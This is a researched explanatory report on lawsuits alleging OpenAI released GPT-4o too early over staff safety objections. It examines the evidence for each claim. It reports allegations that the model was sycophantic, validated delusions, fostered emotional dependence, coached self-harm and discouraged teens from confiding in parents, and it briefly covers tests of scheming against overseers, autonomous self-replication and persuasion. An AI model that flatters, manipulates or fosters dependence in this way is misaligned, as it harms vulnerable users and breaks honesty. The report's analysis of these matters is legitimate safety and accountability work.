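# The allegation that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal safety warnings

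## The lawsuits, the model and what is alleged

GPT-4o is an artificial intelligence model that the San Francisco company OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. It works with text, images and sound, and for more than a year it was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Since August 2025, bereaved families, injured users and, later, state governments have sued the company over ChatGPT. Many of these suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, over the objections of its own safety staff, and built it to flatter users and win their emotional attachment. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in past suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*.

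### The model

OpenAI made GPT-4o available to all ChatGPT users, with higher usage limits for subscribers, so its conversational style reached a very large public at once. The name covers several versions. Developers could choose between releases dated May, August and November 2024, and OpenAI also kept changing the version in ChatGPT. In April 2025 it withdrew one update after widespread reports that the model had become so flattering that it supported delusional or dangerous ideas. The allegation of a rushed launch concerns the May 2024 version, which differed somewhat from the one people were using a year later.

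On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many objected, some because they found GPT-5 flat and missed GPT-4o's warmth, and OpenAI soon restored the older model for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, which prompted more protests, but kept dated versions available to developers through its API. The protests are fair evidence that some people had grown attached to GPT-4o, but whether OpenAI intended this is a separate and disputed question.

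### The suits of 2025

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first of these cases in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. They sued three OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, along with unnamed employees and investors whom they accuse of contributing to an early release. Their main legal claim is design defect, meaning that a product's design makes it unreasonably dangerous. They also claim negligence, failure to warn and wrongful death, and seek damages and a court order for new safeguards.

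A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit, and it sets out what the plaintiff alleges before anyone has proved any of it. In *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025), the parents allege what they did and experienced "upon personal knowledge" and everything else "upon information and belief", which means they have grounds to think it true but did not witness it. Neither parent worked at OpenAI, so their whole account of the launch is alleged upon information and belief. They make this explicit when they describe the length of the safety testing, adding the words "according to reports".

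The Raines amended their complaint that autumn. On 6 November 2025, two legal groups, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed seven more suits in California, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. Four of the suits concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin (23), Amaurie Lacey (17), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joe Ceccanti (48) (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025). The other three were brought by Jacob Irwin (30), Hannah Madden (32) and Allan Brooks (48), whose lawyers allege that ChatGPT caused or worsened their delusions. All seven people first used ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as research, recipes or writing. The groups also announced civil claims of "assisted suicide" and "involuntary manslaughter", in which the lawyers cite criminal statutes to argue that OpenAI was negligent.

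### One proceeding in San Francisco

Later that November the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for all eight cases to go before a single judge. California allows this when suits in different counties depend on the same questions of fact or law. OpenAI and Altman supported the request. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a newer case, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists twelve cases: the original eight plus First County Bank, DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray. Murphy left out a thirteenth, Knowlton, because he had no sign that its lawyers had given proper notice.

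The resulting coordinated proceeding is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431. Murphy recommended that it be held in San Francisco and paused the suits until a coordination trial judge took over. His order determines who will manage the cases and does not address whether any allegation is true.

The lawyers told the Superior Court of California in their petition that the eight cases were alike because all of them involved the same version of GPT-4o and "deaths and harms that arose in or after April 2025". That puts the harm roughly eleven months or more after the launch that the plaintiffs call premature.

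### The suits of 2026

More private suits followed in 2026, including Lines, Doe in April, Hebert in May and Carrier on 11 June. The Tech Justice Law Project filed three more in October.

Governments also began suing in the summer. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June in Highlands County, names Altman and five OpenAI entities as defendants. It appears to be the first such suit by a US state. Bloomberg Law reported that Florida wants civil penalties and, among other changes, an order to stop OpenAI collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September.

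On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a consumer protection suit against OpenAI in their own state's courts. Iowa claims that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, and Arizona claims that it at times discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Nebraska relies on three state laws, including a code for the design of online services used by children (KVSH, *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT*, 2026). The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties. Some of their demands go well beyond chatbots, such as limits on developing self-improving AI unless its makers can show that it is aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8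 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). California's attorney general sued on 16 November over a different issue, AI models acting without proper safeguards (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

Nobody seems to keep an exact public count of the lawsuits. The newsletter Platformer, in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), reported "dozens" of private suits in mid-October, without separating those about GPT-4o from the rest. Private plaintiffs allege harms including suicide, delusions, psychological dependence, isolation from family and, in some cases, murder-suicide. The states also allege bad medical advice and help with planning violent attacks.

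### Six claims inside one allegation

The allegation contains six claims that need different evidence, but plaintiffs tell it as a single story. A reader who finds the beginning convincing is likely to accept the end too. The Raines' original complaint gives the fullest early version of most of the claims.

1. OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google. The Raines allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May. OpenAI had planned GPT-4o for later in the year, they say, and Altman brought it forward to 13 May.

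2. OpenAI cut safety testing short to meet that date. In the Raines' account the company pressed months of planned evaluation into one week. They also object to the kind of testing. Citing the system card for GPT-5 (a system card is OpenAI's published report on a model's safety tests and known risks), they argue that the company judged GPT-4o almost entirely by single-turn tests, which score one reply to one prompt. Multi-turn tests, which score replies within a longer conversation, come closer to how people use a chatbot. Too little time and the wrong method are different faults. Another two months of single-turn tests might have missed the same danger.

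3. Safety staff objected, and Altman overruled them. According to the Raines, staff demanded more time for red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so as to find its weaknesses before release, and Altman "personally overruled them". The parents name nobody who made that request. They do quote an unnamed employee who complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe.

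4. The staff's warnings concerned sycophancy and manipulation. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of the truth or of their own good. This is a much narrower claim than the bare statement that staff objected, and it needs its own proof. Several of the people on whom the Raines rely worked on something else. OpenAI's preparedness team, whose members reportedly called the testing "squeezed", applies the Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks before release. Jan Leike, who resigned within days of the launch, co-led a team charged with preventing catastrophic harm to humanity from AI. Someone in either job could have wanted a delay without having any view on whether GPT-4o flattered lonely users.

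5. OpenAI designed GPT-4o to create attachment. The Raines point to its memory for personal details, its humanlike empathy, its sycophancy, its habit of prolonging conversations and its availability at all hours. They allege that OpenAI wanted users' emotional reliance, meaning dependence on a chatbot for companionship or support to the detriment of other relationships or wellbeing, because reliance would bring market dominance. The claim is about purpose as well as effect. A memory that spares users from repeating themselves has an obvious innocent use, so a list of features cannot show by itself what the company wanted from them.

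6. These choices caused the harm. The Raines call the design defects "a substantial factor" in their son's death. To tie that death to a rushed launch as well, they have to connect decisions of May 2024 with conversations that ran until April 2025, on a model that OpenAI had gone on changing. The design claim has less distance to cover, since a feature can do its damage whether or not the company hurried its release.

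The claims also differ in how much they would matter if proved. Software companies often move a launch to upstage a rival, so a changed date is weak evidence of a safety problem unless testing suffered as a result. Proof that employees had told Altman this model would manipulate vulnerable people, and that he released it anyway, would be far more damaging because it would show he had been warned of the danger.

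### How the wording changed

That most damaging claim has also changed the most between complaints. In the original Raine complaint, the parents allege that OpenAI's executives "knew these emotional attachment features would endanger minors and other vulnerable users". They separately allege that safety staff wanted more time for testing. In their account of the launch, no employee tells Altman that GPT-4o is sycophantic or manipulative.

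*Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* repeats most of that account word for word and adds a claim about the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The Model Spec first appeared on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, and the Raines now allege that OpenAI used it to drop an older rule under which ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. They also allege, on information and belief, that the company's internal data afterwards showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises. Such data would be a kind of internal warning, but because it would have come after the release, it bears on whether OpenAI should have changed or withdrawn the model and cannot show that the company launched it over an objection.

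The amendment also shifts the allegations from haste towards intent. Both versions of the complaint allege that the rushed timetable led to contradictory instructions in the Model Spec. The amended version also alleges that OpenAI removed the refusal rule "strategically", to keep users engaged. The two explanations are in slight tension, although a company can plan a change and still draft it in a rush.

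On 6 November 2025, announcing the seven new suits, Tech Justice Law Project wrote that OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too soon, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". The announcement does not identify a person, date or document behind any such warning. Its supporting details, such as the single week of testing and the word "squeezed", had already appeared in Raine, but one is now stated more strongly. The Raines had alleged that the launch triggered an exodus of safety researchers, whereas Tech Justice Law Project wrote that those researchers "resigned in protest".

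In Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings". This is stronger language than the Raines used, who alleged only that Altman overruled a request for time. The complaint itself is closer to the Raines' lawsuit. A passage quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* alleges, in nearly the Raines' own words, that safety personnel demanded additional time and Altman personally overruled them.

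The complaints are similar partly because the Tech Justice Law Project helped prepare and file the original Raine complaint before leaving that case and bringing the November suits. Florida's lawyers could also read what was already on the public record. The number of suits repeating the launch story therefore adds little to the evidence for it, since a claim taken from one press report is no better supported when ten complaints repeat it.

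The eight states that sued in October 2026 appear to make different claims. According to Xinhua, they accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT overly agreeable, having it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer, and misleading consumers about its safety. Neither Levy nor Xinhua mentions a launch brought forward or a week of testing among the states' claims. If the suits do leave these out, the states could win without proving anything about what happened inside OpenAI in May 2024.

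## How the launch date was set and how long testing took

OpenAI presented GPT-4o in a live webcast on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Events inside the company in the preceding weeks are much harder to establish, because most accounts of them are anonymous.

The Washington Post published a detailed account on 12 July 2024, and the Sun Journal reprinted it in full. In August, OpenAI described its own testing in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), published in Fortune on 1 October, added more details, including the reported role of Murati, then chief technology officer. All of this was public when the Raines sued in 2025. The table gives the source for each step in the story.

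| When (2024) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Outside red teamers start work on early versions of GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| Spring | Altman learns of Google's plans and brings the launch forward from later in the year | *First Amended Complaint* alone |
| April | The preparedness team sees that time will be tight and agrees a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders | Washington Post, from a team representative |
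| A few weeks before launch | The team begins dry runs of its tests | Washington Post, from the same person |
| Before the final tests | OpenAI invites staff to a launch party | Washington Post, from anonymous sources |
| Probably early May | The final tests take a week, or nine days | Washington Post; Kahn and colleagues |
| Before launch | Safety teams ask for more time and Murati says the date cannot move | Kahn and colleagues, from one anonymous source |
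| Before launch | Altman personally overrules staff who want more red teaming | *First Amended Complaint* alone |
| 13 May | OpenAI launches GPT-4o, with text output only | OpenAI; Kahn and colleagues |
| 14 May | Google's conference opens | Kahn and colleagues |
| Late June | The main outside red teaming ends | OpenAI |

### Who chose 13 May

The claim that Google's event influenced the launch date is fairly well supported. Sources told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI knew Google would show new AI features on 14 May and tease a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. They said OpenAI chose 13 May to draw attention away from Google. OpenAI denied this and told the magazine that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. But the two events were a day apart, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

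The claim that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024 has much less support. The Raines cite no document or witness for it, and neither press investigation mentions such a plan. If the date did move, it had probably moved by April, when the preparedness team already knew it would be short of time. Outside red teaming continued until late June, but it concentrated on speech, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4o's new voice features in May. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* put their release in the fall, because safety tests were still under way. The delayed voice release is a simpler explanation for the late testing, though the testing could also have been scheduled for a later launch.

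Altman's role is also uncertain. The Raines allege that he personally overruled the safety staff, but the source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues said that the teams pleaded with Murati, who had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them. This time she told them the timing could not change. She may have been passing on Altman's decision. The Post reported only that "OpenAI's leaders" set the date. Neither investigation describes Altman turning down a request for more time.

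Kahn and colleagues describe Altman pushing out o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, even though many staff thought it was not ready. That episode is easy to confuse with the GPT-4o launch, but the two are separate.

The Raines allege that the investors they are suing knew an early launch would cut testing short. Kahn and colleagues make the milder claim that OpenAI was under pressure to prove its technological lead to potential investors.

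### The week of testing

The Post's account relies on three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. They said some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through a new testing protocol to meet the May date. Employees complained, but the testers still had to fit the evaluations into a single week. By then OpenAI had invited staff to celebrate at one of its San Francisco offices. One of the three said the company had "basically failed at the process".

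According to the Post, many employees were dismayed at how OpenAI treated its new procedure, even though they expected GPT-4o to pass. This is a serious complaint about the company's discipline, but it differs from the claim in later lawsuits that staff had warned the model was dangerous.

A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took place in one week. He said this was long enough to complete them but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it". He also described the team's preparations. Under the fallback plan agreed in April, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed so that it could start as soon as it received the final model, and lined up human evaluators in different cities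 at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the board that reviews the risk scores and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

These preparations make the week look less reckless than it does in the complaints. The fallback plan was a precaution, since it gave OpenAI something else to release if the new version failed. It also let the company keep its launch date whatever the tests found.

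OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She cited "extensive internal and external" tests and the multimedia features that OpenAI had held back for further safety work. She also said the company had committed to giving the process more time in future. The preparedness representative recalled the team concluding, "Let's not do it again." Both conceded that the schedule had been too tight but maintained that the testing was adequate.

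The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* quotes the representative's admissions but omits both his view that a week was sufficient and the employees' expectation that the model would pass. It also quotes the phrase "vaunted new preparedness protocol" when describing what employees reported, although the words are the newspaper's.

### Questions from Congress

Brian Schatz and four other senators wrote to Altman in a letter dated 22 July (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They cited the Post's report when they asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release. They also asked what misuse and safety risks the company had seen after releasing its latest models, and whether it would give government agencies its next major model to test before launch. They wanted answers by 13 August.

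OpenAI replied within weeks. On 8 August, The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan had since written to Altman. According to CapEdge, they wanted more detail on the answers OpenAI had given the Schatz group, including about a new "Integrity Line" for employees to report concerns. A letter from Senator Chuck Grassley about the company's confidentiality agreements, published by his office, also repeated the newspaper's account of the hurried tests. None of these letters contains new evidence about May 2024, but they put the accusation to OpenAI's leaders more than a year before the first family sued.

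### Nine days and a disputed score

The Wall Street Journal covered the subject again on 27 September 2024. According to Slashdot's summary, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), employees complained of rushed product launches and inadequate safety testing. Kahn and colleagues published their fuller timeline four days later. They noted that the Journal had already reported parts of it, and said that multiple sources had independently confirmed those parts to them.

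In this version, the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. One source called the launch "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards". The one-week and nine-day figures may describe the same stretch of work. If that work continued right up to the launch, it began between about 4 and 6 May and was still under way when OpenAI published its first Model Spec on 8 May.

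The accounts differ more seriously on whether the tests were finished. The preparedness representative told the Post that a week was enough to complete them. Kahn and colleagues report that testing "was not entirely concluded or verified" at launch, although the safety team had made a preliminary judgment that GPT-4o was safe to release. Both accounts could be true if the team had run its tests but not yet checked all the results.

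A source told Kahn and colleagues that, after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the model's ability to change people's views or get them to act. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", but the researcher told colleagues it might be "high". Under its own rules, OpenAI could not release a model rated "high" until it had reduced the risk.

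OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk. The article does not explain the flaw, so this claim is difficult to assess. OpenAI added that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May, which is weak evidence because the number of users does not measure how persuasive a model is. The report of higher ratings comes from one anonymous person's account of a colleague's finding.

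### What the final tests covered

The hurried tests were part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply it. According to the Post, OpenAI defined catastrophic risks as events that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or severe harm to many people. In 2024 the framework covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model acting autonomously. OpenAI rated each one low, medium, high or critical, and the highest rating became the model's overall rating. On the scorecard accompanying the system card, OpenAI states that it can deploy a model only if the rating after safeguards is medium or below.

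To assess the risk of cyberattacks, OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 hacking puzzles, allowing ten attempts at each. The model solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. For biological weapons, experts and novices answered questions relevant to making them, with help from the internet, GPT-4o or a special version of it that did not refuse dangerous requests. For autonomy, testers gave the model tasks such as setting up a copy of an AI model on a rented server. GPT-4o failed all 100 trials, although it completed some of the steps. OpenAI rated all three risks low.

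OpenAI tested persuasion by comparing articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o against articles by professional writers, to see which shifted people's opinions on political topics more. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, which put the text version just over the threshold for a medium rating. That made GPT-4o's overall rating medium too.

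The voice version scored low for persuasion risk after a study with more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. GPT-4o's audio clips moved opinions 78% as much as a human's clips, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effects had almost disappeared. A study with a one-week follow-up could hardly fit into a one-week test, so OpenAI probably did some of this work before or after the final rush.

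Persuasion is the closest of the four risks to the harm that families now allege, but the test measured whether GPT-4o changed people's political opinions. A sycophantic model agrees with what users already think, so a lonely user could come to depend on GPT-4o without changing any political opinion. OpenAI later stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, a change that some critics highlighted when Fortune (2025) covered the revised version that April.

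### What outside testers did

The external red teaming was broader and lasted much longer. OpenAI recruited more than 100 people from 29 countries, who between them spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds including psychology, healthcare and child safety. They worked in four phases:

1. Ten people tried early versions with speech and text, in single-turn conversations.
2. Thirty people tested versions with early safeguards, which also accepted images. Some of their conversations were multi-turn.
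3. Sixty-five people tested improved safeguards in multi-turn conversations.
4. Sixty-five people talked to near-final versions in real time, through the voice mode of ChatGPT's iPhone app.

(These figures add up to 170, so some people may have taken part more than once.)

The testing began about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May and ended about six weeks after it. OpenAI does not date the individual phases, so the exact amount of testing done before the launch is unknown. The fourth phase probably took place largely or wholly after the launch, since it used voice features that OpenAI had not yet released.

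Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, also assessed GPT-4o only after its text launch, too late to influence the decision to release it. METR gave it 86 long tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo judged it unlikely that the model could scheme catastrophically against the people overseeing it.

The Raines point out that the framework called for third-party auditors for high-risk systems. The late assessments would breach the framework only if GPT-4o had counted as high-risk, and OpenAI had rated it medium. The Raines' argument is much stronger if the disputed finding on persuasion was correct.

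The red teamers' work was also closer than the preparedness team's to the dangers at issue in the lawsuits. Their subjects included self-harm and the risk that people would treat the model as human. OpenAI says some users in early testing spoke as if they had formed a bond with it. So the company did some work on the right subjects before launch, though a test conversation with several turns is very different from months of daily use.

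### Whether months became a week

The Raines cite "reports" for their claim that months of planned testing became one week. The one-week figure is well supported, since the Post's anonymous sources and the preparedness team's representative agree on it, and Kahn and colleagues reported a similar figure of nine days.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had planned months of testing. The Post wrote that testers "compressed" the evaluations, which implies that they would normally have taken longer, but it did not say how long OpenAI had planned to spend. The protocol was new, so there was no established routine to compare them with.

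A longer timetable had a precedent in GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to test the model in August 2022. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (April 2025) relayed complaints from eight OpenAI employees and outside testers. They said they had "just days" to evaluate new models, work that would normally take several months, and recalled having six months for GPT-4. The Raines may have had the TechBriefly report in mind. It supports the view that OpenAI's testing became shorter over time, but it is not evidence of a plan for GPT-4o.

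OpenAI tested GPT-4o for more than a week. Outside red teaming had been under way since March, and OpenAI says it ran preparedness evaluations throughout training, followed by "a final sweep before model launch". This account is the company's own, published four weeks after the Post's report, but it fits the representative's remark that the team had already tested an earlier version. The disputed week was probably the final sweep.

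The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the Raines'. OpenAI left a week or slightly more for the final catastrophic-risk tests on the finished model and kept to its launch date despite staff objections. A court could still find that careless, but it is less serious than the Raines' claim that OpenAI compressed months of safety work into seven days. Nobody has yet produced public evidence for that claim.

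### Whether more time would have exposed the harm

More time for the same tests would almost certainly not have revealed the danger that the families describe, because hacking puzzles and questions about biological weapons don't measure how GPT-4o talks to a depressed teenager. The extra time might have settled the persuasion score, and a confirmed high rating would have stopped the release until OpenAI reduced the risk. In that case a delay could have protected users by accident, although a fix for political persuasion might not have made the model less flattering.

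The plaintiffs have a better argument about red teaming, which the Raines say staff wanted more of. A July launch would have let the outside testers finish first. It might also have given exhausted safety teams time to investigate the signs of attachment to the model that had appeared in testing.

Even then, OpenAI would have needed to treat its findings as a reason to wait. It described the early signs as apparently benign and proposed further study, but did not make that study a condition of release. A year after the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that it still had no specific pre-release tests for sycophancy and that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the deployment process. A few more weeks in May 2024 would therefore have helped only if OpenAI had used them to develop and run new tests.

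## Who warned, when and about what

The staff who reportedly asked for more time before the launch are still anonymous, so the plaintiffs rely on four named critics of the company to argue that OpenAI's leaders knew the danger: Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever, William Saunders and Helen Toner. In 2026 their lawyers added Mira Murati and other witnesses from a trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI. These people raised serious concerns, but the plaintiffs quote none of them telling OpenAI before 13 May 2024 that GPT-4o was sycophantic or could damage users' mental health.

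### Jan Leike

Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control future AI systems more intelligent than people. Leike resigned the week GPT-4o launched and gave his reasons on X on 17 May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute", the computing power it needed for its research.

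Kahn (2024) investigated the second complaint in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. One source pointed out that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%, so in theory the company could have kept its promise by providing most of the capacity in the fourth year. The dispute was about long-term research and was not directly connected to GPT-4o's testing.

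Leike's remark about "shiny products" is broader. He didn't name GPT-4o, and he was describing a decline "over the past years", though it is reasonable to suspect that he had the model in mind because he made the remark four days after its launch. In the same posts, he said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and wanted more work on preparing for the next generations of models. His list of neglected subjects included security, monitoring and societal impact, but not flattery, emotional reliance or mental health.

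Altman replied that Leike was right and that "we have a lot more to do", according to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). In a joint post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". They accepted that OpenAI's safety work had to improve, but did not say that GPT-4o was unsafe.

Two of the 2026 complaints put these events in the wrong order. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* says that safety researchers gave this warning, that Altman agreed, and that he "instead" overruled his safety team and rushed GPT-4o to market. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* gives the same sequence. But Leike posted his criticism after the launch, so Altman could not have ignored it when he released the model. The criticism could still matter to the case because Altman knew from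 17 May 2024 that a senior safety researcher thought OpenAI was putting products first. That knowledge bears on how carefully the company should have handled later updates.

### Ilya Sutskever

Jay Edelson, the Raines' lead lawyer, made the boldest claim about a resignation. On the day they sued, he wrote on X that they expected to show a jury that OpenAI's safety team had objected to GPT-4o's release. He added that one of the company's top safety researchers had "quit over it". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* names the researcher as Sutskever. Edelson was predicting what the evidence would show and did not produce any. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege more loosely that the launch "triggered an immediate exodus" and note that Sutskever resigned the next day.

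Sutskever gave a different account in his farewell post on X on 14 May 2024. He did not mention GPT-4o, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) under its leaders, including Altman. He said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. Departing executives are often polite, so this post alone would not settle the matter.

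His absence from the company is stronger evidence. Sutskever sat on the board that fired Altman in November 2023, and he later said he regretted his part in the firing. According to Kahn, he never returned to work after OpenAI rehired Altman, and he neither directed the Superalignment team nor had access to its work. He could still have heard about the GPT-4o launch and disapproved of it, but he had effectively stopped working at OpenAI six months earlier for reasons unrelated to the model.

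Sutskever testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. He said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty for the board. The resulting document was 52 pages long, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe AGI. In the Lines complaint, Tech Justice Law quotes Sutskever's accusation that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another.

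Sutskever wrote the memo for a board that fired Altman six months before GPT-4o came out, so it cannot record an objection to the decision to launch on 13 May. It is still evidence about Altman's credibility, which would matter if a jury had to choose between his account of the launch and someone else's.

The Lines complaint also gives a reason to doubt Edelson's claim. Its lawyers had Sutskever's trial testimony and quoted the parts that hurt Altman. If Sutskever had sworn that he quit over GPT-4o, they would surely have used that too. Instead, they write in their account of the launch that Altman "infuriated" Sutskever by rushing releases, citing a Bloomberg article from 19 November 2023, almost six months before GPT-4o appeared.

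### William Saunders and Helen Toner

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* says that "after the rushed launch" Saunders, a former research engineer at OpenAI, revealed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. It does not say when or where he made the remark, or which product he was discussing. He left OpenAI in February 2024, three months before the launch, so anything he saw there happened before then, and the remark does not show that he watched the GPT-4o tests.

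His statement is still useful to the plaintiffs as evidence of habit. If OpenAI had already hurried safety work to meet release dates, the reports of a squeezed schedule in May 2024 are easier to believe. But the quote is about the quality of the work and doesn't mention sycophancy or mental health. Fortune (2025) later listed Saunders among twelve former employees behind a court filing in Musk's case, which concerned nonprofit control of the company.

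Toner was one of the directors who fired Altman in November 2023, when the board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. She explained the decision in a podcast interview in late May 2024. The Raines quote her as saying that Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events and "in some cases" lied outright to the board. They add, in their own words, that this was "about critical safety risks".

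The addition has some basis, because Toner did say in the interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. As another example, she said the board had learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. Both complaints concern her time as a director, which ended six months before GPT-4o's release, and she was not describing that launch.

### Was there an exodus?

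Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the months leading up to August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The Raines allege that the GPT-4o launch caused these departures, which is harder to establish.

Some departures came too early to have been a response to the launch. Eight days after it, Kahn counted at least six safety researchers, besides Leike and Sutskever, who had left in recent months. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. The launch may have finally prompted some later departures.

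At the TED conference on 11 April 2025, an interviewer asked Altman about the resignations. According to the Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, he acknowledged "different views" about AI safety, pointed to OpenAI's track record and said there are "people who will say all sorts of things". He then defended releasing AI gradually, saying that OpenAI learns to make systems safe by deploying them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low".

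The argument is reasonable, since no laboratory test can fully reproduce months of ordinary use. But the approach makes the public part of the experiment. It also depends on the early stakes being low and on the company noticing problems and acting on them. In the quoted remarks, Altman was defending a general method and did not say whether he overruled staff who wanted more time in May 2024.

### What the Musk trial added

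The newer complaints often cite Murati's recorded testimony. She said Altman was "creating chaos" and that she worried about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The lawyers in the Lines complaint also say that Altman lied to her about a model's safety review, but they do not name the model.

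The model in question was probably GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to Sarkari Forms, Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman had been dishonest about that model's launch and had misrepresented the legal department's position. Toner testified that Altman decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, which assesses models before release. Murati may have been describing the same episode.

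Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026). She also said that OpenAI probably took a better approach to safety than Musk's company, xAI.

This testimony helps the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI had a pattern of releasing products without timely safety reviews, but it only partly fits the GPT-4o allegation. The witnesses described missing or late reviews. OpenAI did run its final tests on GPT-4o before the launch, and the dispute is over whether it rushed them.

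Murati would also be an awkward witness for the families. She helped decide to refuse Leike's team extra computing power and, by one anonymous account, told the safety teams that the GPT-4o launch date could not move. If lawyers called her to attack Altman's honesty, OpenAI would probably ask about her own decisions.

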